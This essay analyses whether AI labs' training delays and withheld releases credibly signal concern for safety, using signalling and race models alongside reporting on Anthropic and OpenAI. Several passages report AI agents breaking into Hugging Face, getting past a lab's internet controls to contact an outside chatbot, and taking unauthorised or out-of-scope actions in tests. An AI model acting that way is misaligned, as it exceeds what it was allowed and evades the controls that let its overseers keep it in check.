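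Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and argues that it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. According to the paper, Anthropic wanted to promote good norms in the industry, not to win back the money later through a larger market share.

That last judgement is the weakest part of the comparison. A signal should let outsiders infer a motive they can't see, but the comparison states the motive as well as the cost. Anthropic might also have held Claude back because the product wasn't ready, or because demand for chatbots was still unknown. In February 2026, Amodei still gave the generous explanation, saying the company had feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports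 his claim that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The contrast with OpenAI is still useful, because publishing a system card costs a company much less than keeping a finished product off the market.

### The paper and OpenAI's board

Toner was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when she co-wrote this praise of its rival. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's account that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report, based on an unnamed source, that he played the directors off against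 one another.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and he was back within five days. The evidence suggests that a longer dispute led to the firing, though people sometimes attribute it to the paper. Toner says the directors were already talking seriously about firing him when the paper came out. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, report her testimony that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, led to the decision.

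Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then a director, is a useful witness because he sided with Toner against Altman but disliked her paper. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and thought they should fire Altman. He also testified that Toner's article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI board member, and that at one point he had supported removing her. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's founders. Those ties are a reason to check the paper's praise of Anthropic against other evidence, though Toner's seat on OpenAI's board also gave her a reason to favor OpenAI.

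Altman's anger suggests that he thought a reputation for carelessness could seriously damage a lab. The firing also tested the nonprofit board's power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, which was supposed to keep the company to its mission. When the board used that power, staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned with a new board. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The directors said they fired Altman for dishonesty, so the episode did not directly test a promise about safety. But it showed that a formal power to restrain a lab is of little use if exercising it would wreck the company.

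### What a six-week delay can prove

A delay is evidence of a lab's sincerity if it lasts longer than an insincere lab would wait. Suppose a lab loses c in sales and competitive position for each week of delay, and a delay long enough to impress people earns it a one-off gain in reputation worth R. An insincere lab cares only about these two things. Waiting d weeks leaves it with R − cd, so it will not wait longer than R/c weeks.

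A sincere lab also values avoiding the risk, at b a week. Its net loss is therefore only c − b a week, and it will wait up to R/(c − b) weeks. This assumes that b is smaller than c, so concern about risk alone isn't enough to make the lab wait. A delay longer than R/c weeks but shorter than R/(c − b) weeks then distinguishes a sincere lab from an insincere one, because only the sincere lab would choose it.

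The example below uses invented numbers, with c at 100 and b at 60, to compare a modest reward for looking careful with a large one.

| | R = 300 | R = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere lab's result from a six-week delay | 300 − 600 = −300 | 800 − 600 = +200 |
| Sincere lab's result from a six-week delay | 300 − 240 = +60 | 800 − 240 = +560 |
| Delays that only a sincere lab would choose | 3 to 7.5 weeks | 8 to 20 weeks |

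A given delay proves less as the reward for looking careful grows. A six-week delay is good evidence of sincerity with the modest reward, because an insincere lab would lose by copying it. The same delay shows nothing when the reward is large, since either lab would gladly wait six weeks to get it.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large its R is, and its executives may not know either. It could be very large, because a slightly better reputation is worth a lot to a newly listed company. But David Sacks and others in Washington treat Anthropic's warnings as a reason to distrust it, which reduces R. Suppose an observer thinks R is equally likely to be 300 or 800. A sincere lab would wait six weeks in both cases, and an insincere one only if R is 800, so seeing the delay should double the observer's odds that the lab is sincere. That would not be enough to convince anyone who started out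 very sceptical.

When R is 300, even the sincere lab refuses to wait eight weeks, so a lab that ignored Sacks's dare to slow down could still care about the risk. The sincere lab also needs the reputational gain to make waiting worthwhile, so profiting from a delay doesn't prove that a lab is insincere.

If a lab thought the benefit of a week's delay was greater than what it would lose by waiting, it would wait even if nobody praised it. The benefit depends on how much a delay by one lab reduces the danger. A lab that expects its rivals to carry on may think its own delay would reduce the danger very little, so it might not wait even if it believes that AI could well kill everyone.

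The cost c can also be lower than it looks. If a lab's new data centre is late, for example, waiting might cost it only 20 a week instead of 100. With R at 300, an insincere lab would then wait up to 15 weeks, so a six-week delay would not show that a lab is sincere. So it matters whether Anthropic had the chips to start training in November.

The model leaves out how audiences learn. If people realised that any lab would wait six weeks, they would stop rewarding the wait, and a careful lab would have to wait longer to stand out. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related questions of how easily a company can fake a signal and how perverse incentives change what a signal means. In 2022 few people would have praised a company for withholding a chatbot they had never heard of. By April 2026, when Anthropic published what the University of Maryland's *The Deferral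 Trap* describes as a 244-page system card for a model it would not release to the public, everyone in the industry could see that caution attracted attention. The later decision may have been just as sincere, but its motive is harder to judge.

### Pledges, hidden delays and real safety

A lab that promises to slow down only if its rivals do loses nothing until they join. If an insincere lab thinks there is a 5% chance of that, then with the numbers above, its expected loss from pledging a six-week delay is 5% of 600, or 30, so it would make the pledge for any reputational gain above 30. Such a pledge is therefore weak evidence of the lab's motive. It can still be useful because it shows rivals what they could get by joining. Each lab loses less in a joint slowdown than it would by slowing down alone, because it falls less far behind the others. A joint slowdown is therefore weaker evidence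 of any single lab's sincerity, though it probably does more to reduce the danger.

A hidden delay sends no signal at the time, but it can be unusually good evidence of sincerity if it comes to light later. When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, the public had no product to miss, so the decision could not have reassured many people then. But if a lab expected no praise for a delay, it expected almost no reputational benefit, and an insincere lab would not have waited even a week. Outsiders usually learn about such decisions from the lab, however, after it has found out that they make a good story. Records from the time, such as internal messages, would be more convincing than an executive's recollection.

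Even a perfect signal shows only what a lab wants. In the model, b is the lab's own estimate of the benefit, which can be wrong. Eli Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining gains the public only a few days, however sincere the lab is.

Binding law is useful partly because it makes motives matter less. Sincere and insincere labs both have to obey it, so compliance isn't evidence of what either believes. Asking for a law can be evidence of sincerity, but it is usually weak evidence when the law is unlikely to pass. A lab gives better evidence when it supports a specific bill that would cost it money and might pass.

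A statement in a prospectus is more binding than talk, because investors can sue if it is materially false, but less binding than a law. Liability depends on what the company knew and planned when it filed, so if Anthropic later shortened its training delay for a new reason, the original statement would not have been false.

The table compares these kinds of act and outside access for evaluators. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular pledge or law can be much stronger or weaker.

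| Kind of act | Cost to the lab | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Very little, apart from embarrassment if the lab acts differently | Fully public | Easy to reverse with another essay |
| Conditional pledge | Nothing until the named rivals join | The words are public, but people may dispute whether rivals have met the condition | Easy to drop before rivals join, harder afterwards |
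| Delayed release | Lost sales each week, though the lab may still use the model internally | Visible only if outsiders know that the model exists and roughly when it was due | The lab can release at any time but cannot recover lost weeks |
| Statement in a prospectus | Legal liability if it is materially false | Fully public | The lab cannot take it back after selling shares, but its plans can change |
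| Outside access | Staff time, some risk to trade secrets and possible bad findings, for as long as access lasts | Evaluators may see a great deal, the public only what they can publish | The lab can usually end it, at some cost to its reputation |
| Binding law | Compliance costs and penalties while the law is in force | The text is public, but finding breaches may require inspections | Only lawmakers or courts can undo it, though labs can lobby or sue |

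## What holding models back has cost the labs

In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. How much of this was voluntary depends on the case, and thezvi suspects that circumstances sometimes left Anthropic no choice. The table lists the main cases since 2019, excluding delays that governments imposed.

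| Held back | From whom | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The public | February to November 2019 | Misuse, such as mass-produced fake text |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | The public | Several months from 2022 | Fear of starting an arms race |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Everyone except selected partners | February to June 2026 | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
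| Some training of unreleased models (OpenAI) | OpenAI itself | Two weeks in August 2026, then an open-ended pause in September | Agents that acted without permission |
| Some training of unreleased models (Anthropic) | Anthropic itself | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The public | From late September 2026, with no new date | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope |
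| Pretraining of the next Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic itself | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Security of the model's weights, and alignment |
| New frontier models (Anthropic) | The general public | Open-ended, announced on 30 November 2026 | Weak detection of misuse |

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a small version and ending with the full one. It had no commercial product in 2019, so it lost almost no sales by waiting. Bau (2026), an AI researcher who admires Anthropic, recalls that the staged release "felt like theater" because OpenAI "never had anything on the line". He wrote this in the week that Anthropic, which did have something to lose, announced Mythos Preview.

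Anthropic probably gave up far more by holding back the first Claude, since Amodei says the decision lost the company its lead in consumer AI. But demand for chatbots was still unknown in 2022, so Anthropic can't have known how much it would lose.

### Mythos Preview

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June.

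Anthropic gave up less than four months of general sales by withholding Mythos Preview. Every lab needs time to test a finished model and prepare it for sale, and Anthropic didn't announce this one until April. If that preparation normally takes a month or two, withholding the model cost two or three months of general sales. Selected partners paid for access during that time, which recovered some of the revenue, and Anthropic could still use the model in its own research.

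A more serious objection is that Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve Mythos to everyone. A large model takes a lot of computing power to run, and a company short of chips would have had to take some away from existing customers. Anthropic was buying capacity in a hurry. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Between May and October it signed or amended several agreements to rent chips from Musk's SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion. The general release in June came soon after the first SpaceXAI agreement, as one would expect if chips had been the obstacle.

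Anthropic's worry about misuse seems to have been real, though a shortage of chips may have made it easier to restrict the Mythos line. The shortage does not explain how Anthropic chose its customers, because a company short of chips can raise its prices and sell to whoever pays most, without vetting anyone. In November, months after the new capacity began to arrive, Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to vetted organisations while selling Fable to everyone.

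The government restrictions that Fortune reported in July can't explain the hold either, because they came later. But they make the sacrifice look a little smaller, since officials willing to restrict such models in the summer might have cut short a general release in April.

Anthropic's accounts don't show how much revenue it lost by holding back its best model. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when it was holding the model back, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but it might have grown even faster otherwise. In the third quarter revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion, which thezvi, in his analysis of Anthropic's prospectus, considers disappointing by the company's standards. He blames a rough patch in which customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Giving up several months' lead in the spring might have caused that rough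 patch, but releasing some mediocre models could also explain it.

Mythos is still the best example of a lab giving up sales of a product that worked. Customers wanted the model, and the main danger was that some of them might use it to harm other people. Amodei's estimate of the cost is plausible, but he gave it months later while defending his record, and he has published nothing that would let anyone check it.

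### Pauses after the break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

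The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet controls on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Agents need tools for most of the work companies want to sell, so a long pause would be expensive. But the pause applied only to the most capable models, and OpenAI unveiled another model, GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September.

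These pauses are weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety. A company whose software has broken into someone else's computers has to find out why, whether or not it worries about human extinction. If it carries on and the same thing happens again, it faces lawsuits, angry customers and questions from officials about why it didn't stop the first time. The pauses do show that OpenAI can halt important work quickly, even though it says competition makes slowing down difficult.

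Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after two incidents came to light in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave security work to pretraining researchers, and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the reassigned engineers made up almost 3% of its staff.

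The halt to new features is the most telling part, because companies sell features and the incidents had happened in tests, some of them run with the model's usual safeguards deliberately switched off by Anthropic. Fixing only the testing arrangements would have been cheaper. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful, since it was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars and a second round of break-ins would have come at a very bad time.

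GPT-6.1 Astra is the most prominent product OpenAI has withheld. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given.

That would be a serious defect even if nobody worried about catastrophe. A business that gives an agent access to its email and accounts needs it to follow instructions, because an agent that exceeds them could delete files, spend money or break the law on the business's behalf. OpenAI might have lost more by selling the model than by shelving it. The decision would be stronger evidence of the company's priorities if customers had been happy with the model and only outsiders had been at risk, as they were with Mythos.

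The cost also depends on how soon OpenAI can sell a better model. When thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, he was already looking forward to a 6.2 version of Astra. If OpenAI repairs the fault and sells the next version instead, it will have lost some weeks of revenue but kept most of what it learned from the model it withheld.

### How much six weeks is worth

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announces the delay to the next Claude. He writes that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic had therefore judged itself unready by a standard that it had just raised and has not published.

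The essay also announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. News reports often treated the two decisions as one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in the model's release, although Anthropic had postponed the start of its training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that neither decision affected the models already on sale.

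How much six weeks matters in the race depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is 46% of its lead. It would be about 69% of a two-month lead and about 35% of a four-month lead. American labs lead China by six to twelve months, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead.

The delay can also be measured by how much models improve in that time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress adds about 1.7 points, close to the gap between the top two labs in September, so a delay of this length could plausibly put the leading lab behind its nearest rival. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, six weeks might add closer to 3.5 points, though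 Epoch's index had shown no such acceleration by September.

These figures assume that starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks behind, which is too pessimistic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued. Researchers could use the time to find better methods, which may let a run that starts in January make up part of the delay. Anthropic is also revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning exercises to improve alignment, and cleaner training data may also produce a more capable model.

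RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI that autumn about as much as they slowed Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI, its main competitor, although it still lost ground to Google.

Anthropic might have started in November anyway. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November gives this some support. As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. But many employees must know the schedule, and one of them could expose a false claim.

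A shortage of chips could explain this delay too. Anthropic told investors that it expected all the capacity it was renting from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month, to be available in December. A January start would come soon after, though nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to train the new model on those chips. The company also now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. If those clusters weren't ready in November, the security and hardware explanations would both be true. Anthropic would have been waiting for equipment, but only because it had decided that its existing equipment wasn't secure enough.

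The hold on new releases had done the labs little harm by early December. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the two 5.2 models seven weeks later. At that pace, the next launch would have come in the last days of December, so customers had not yet missed anything. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei said holding back both internal and commercial launches had led to costly delays. The internal delays may matter more, because a lab that doesn't use its newest model loses that model's help with research.

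The largest loss could turn out to be the staff moved to safety work. The dozens of technical employees Anthropic has already moved will stay there indefinitely, and the 100 or more who are following them include several senior leaders. They come mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. Those teams lose much more when a hundred people work on something else for a year than when a training run starts six weeks late, because everyone can do other research during the delay. Some of the safety work would be worth doing for commercial reasons, since a thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's main product. But if Anthropic had wanted only good publicity, it could have announced the delay without moving its senior researchers.

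### Why the share price is a poor guide

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise alone does not show that investors thought the delay would cost nothing, or that they liked it.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of their opinion of Amodei. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened, and more than half of the day's rise came later, as the close approached. Traders can also buy early to sell to the funds, so even the first 7% may not reflect only investors' reaction to the essay.

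Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors who sold because Claude could replace the software had an equally good reason to buy Anthropic's shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

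Investors had already known about the delay for five weeks, because it was in the prospectus. On 30 November they learned only that "more than a month" meant at least six weeks.

Even without these complications, the share price would not reveal what the delay cost. If all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and the delay sets its sales back by six weeks, sales that grow by 45% a quarter would be about 16% lower than they would have been. At the third-quarter level, that is roughly $2.6 billion a quarter, or about 0.2% of the company's value of around $1.3 trillion. That value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading before settling near $1.3 trillion, and nobody could find an effect of 0.2% in a share price that moves so much.

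The rise shows that Amodei could announce a delay without frightening investors, which he may not have known beforehand, but it doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. If he expects the same reaction next time, announcing another delay will take slightly less courage.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its prospectus (Form S-1) and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could reduce its revenue. The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

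The statement about the training run deserves more trust than the warning that safety might hurt revenue, because it describes something that had already happened. Investors can sue over a risk a company hid, but hardly ever over one it described that never materialised, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning is therefore weak evidence that safety has hurt revenue much.

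Reporters were struck that Anthropic mentioned existential risk to investors at all. thezvi, who already knew Anthropic's views, was struck by how brief the mention was. He found that the company also treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei told the public that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead. The two accounts are compatible, since the first is mostly about the future and the second about the past. But investors heard less than the public about sacrifices for safety, as each audience would probably prefer.

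thezvi reads the prospectus as Anthropic's refusal to do anything alone to slow down, except for the embedded evaluators. Anthropic has since gone slightly further by starting a trial of its 14-day rule in November without waiting for anyone else. The pretraining delay, which appears in the same prospectus, was also its own decision. Anthropic seems to have ruled out a slowdown large enough to make it lose its place at the frontier.

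thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If Anthropic believes that, postponing a training run by six weeks is one of the smaller sacrifices it could make. Using Claude much less to build the next Claude would be a larger one. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would limit that use somewhat, but it would also limit his competitors.

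Anthropic also told investors about the risks of moving too fast. Self-improvement could copy faults that are "difficult to detect or remediate" from one model into the next, and new models could arrive faster than the company could evaluate them. A serious accident at any lab could damage the whole industry, and the harm might be too large for insurers to cover. These risks reduce the true cost of a delay. A six-week delay that prevented one major incident could easily pay for itself, and a shareholder who cared only about money might support it.

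Anthropic can also absorb the cost more easily than most companies. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors would struggle to remove Amodei for ordering a delay, though they could sell their shares.

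However, the money has to cover Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Earlier reports put them at $518 billion.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public loss came from refusing to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. It refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

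Anthropic challenged the label in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

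This cost is harder to explain away than most of the others. Anthropic had a working product and a customer willing to pay for it, so a chip shortage or a late model can't account for the refusal. The company may not have expected the government to react so strongly. But it learned the consequences in February and still hadn't given in when it sold shares, even though a settlement would have removed an awkward passage from its prospectus.

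Anthropic's refusal probably had some benefits too. Many AI researchers dislike military work, and some customers may prefer a supplier that has stood up to the government on surveillance. Anthropic also couldn't know in February how the courts would rule, and a quick victory would have made its losses look small compared with these benefits.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large loss on principle. But that principle concerned what people may do with AI, and the company could keep building more powerful models throughout the dispute. Slowing down would require it to give up some of the progress its whole business depends on, and no customer or court has yet tested whether it would do that.

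## How competition shapes when models are released

Jacob Coxon and Samuel Marks both describe colleagues who fear AI but keep building it because they expect someone less careful would build it if they stopped. A lab could believe its own warnings, reason correctly about its rivals, and still hurry, so this explanation is not necessarily an excuse, though it can sound like one.

### A race in which every team fears disaster

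Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's caution. If the winner chose 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

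A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its caution by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much ability matters compared with caution. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, where s is the probability that the AI works and e, the team's enmity, is what the team loses if a rival's AI works instead. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that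 figure is above 1.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. The figures are the probability of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

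More competing teams usually make disaster more likely, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the disaster it might cause by winning. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Hostility between teams always increases the danger, because it makes losing worse for them.

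The paper finds, surprisingly, that information can make teams less cautious. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all choose the same level of caution. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a strong team that knows a rival is close behind.

Every team in this model knows the exact odds of a disaster and would lose everything in one, yet teams can still rush. A lab's haste is therefore poor evidence that it disbelieves its own warnings. Enmity between teams needn't involve hatred. Anthropic, for example, argues that the world is better off with safety-focused labs at the frontier, which is a reason to care who wins. If every team in the model thinks that way about itself, every team takes fewer precautions.

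The teams choose only once, though, and they cannot watch one another, respond or make agreements. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a repeated race responded to their opponent's last move and to who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies may behave differently from people playing a game, but a lab that delays a model on its own risks falling behind, the position in which these players took the most risks.

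### When slowing down pays

In a smaller example, two labs each choose whether to slow down. Each number is an invented measure of how much one lab values an outcome, with the risk of disaster already included.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability p, a lab's expected payoff is 4p if it paces and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3.

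Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. A lab then does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 5 rather than 4 if the rival paces and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race. With the original numbers, the labs face a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. In that game, it is stable for both labs to pace and also for both to race.

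Fear of disaster can turn the first game into the second. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to a lab if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. A lab that puts the risk of disaster at 40% values racing alone at 0.6 × 5, or 3. A lab that puts the risk at 10% values it at 4.5, so it always races. In this example the game changes at 20%, and two equally sincere executives on either side of that figure would behave differently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related case against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing increases both the risks and the chance that opponents will race too.

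A lab that is worried about safety may still race if it doesn't trust its rival enough to slow down, and outsiders can't tell it apart from a lab that only wants to win. They would learn more once the lab had good reason to trust its rival. A worried lab would then probably slow down, while a lab that only wants to win would probably keep racing, at least if it thought nobody would notice.

Fear of a particular rival has the opposite effect. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is reckless, so that pacing while the rival races is worth −4 instead of 0. If the other numbers stay the same, the lab now needs to be 86% confident that the rival will pace before it will pace too. Anthropic's leaders seem to have both fears. Their fear of the technology makes them more willing to slow down, but their fear of less responsible developers makes them less willing to do it alone.

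### Four rivals and conditional pledges

The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If any one of four rivals could spoil a slowdown, and the lab is 90% confident in each, the chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds it needs. This assumes that the rivals decide independently, but they would probably watch one another. One lab's decision to slow down could then encourage the rest, and one refusal could end the arrangement.

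Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applies this reasoning to Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. She argues that coordination fails if one party doesn't comply, so Meta's arrival at the frontier ends any hope of pacing development there. Her premise is too strong as a general rule, because a company that refuses to slow down undermines a slowdown only if it can get far enough ahead to make the others regret their restraint. Meta is better able to do that now that its models are at the frontier, but the others could also agree to a smaller slowdown.

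A lab can also promise to pace only if its rivals do. If it could immediately see what they were doing, this pledge would protect it from the worst result, 0, because it would get 4 if they paced and 2 if they raced. A frightened lab would have good reason to make the pledge and keep it. A lab that valued racing alone at 5 would also make the pledge, since 4 is better than 2, but it would cheat if it could. The pledge is therefore most useful for reassuring labs that want to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. Some labs have put the opposite condition into their safety frameworks, allowing themselves weaker safeguards if a rival moves first.

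### What rivals can see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

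If the danger is low, lasting restraint is impossible because each firm gains too much by racing. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. They can keep pacing because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will race permanently. If the danger is high, pacing remains stable but unconditional racing doesn't, because a leader would rather slow down for a while than face the risk. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the danger is moderate when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

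The firms in the paper are indifferent to everyone else's losses, though it notes that pacing would be easier if they cared. Labs might therefore slow down for selfish reasons if they thought the danger was great enough, so even a lasting joint slowdown wouldn't show that their leaders cared about the public.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so when the danger is moderate, pacing can last only if the rival learns of the progress quickly. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information adds danger, but the teams they study can't react to what they learn. Because labs can react, openness is more useful to them. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI say some unreleased models are far more capable than anything on sale, so a rival that watches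 only public launches may notice a breach late.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab could achieve alone. Its model has three labs and covers the period between AI automating AI engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

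| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down almost completely, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would, and its rivals slow down slightly instead of speeding up. But the lab has to give up almost all its capability research to achieve this. If it cuts capability work only to 10% of its research, the risk falls from 75% to 68%.

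The gap is large because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since all three labs share that danger. The chance of catastrophe from racing also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

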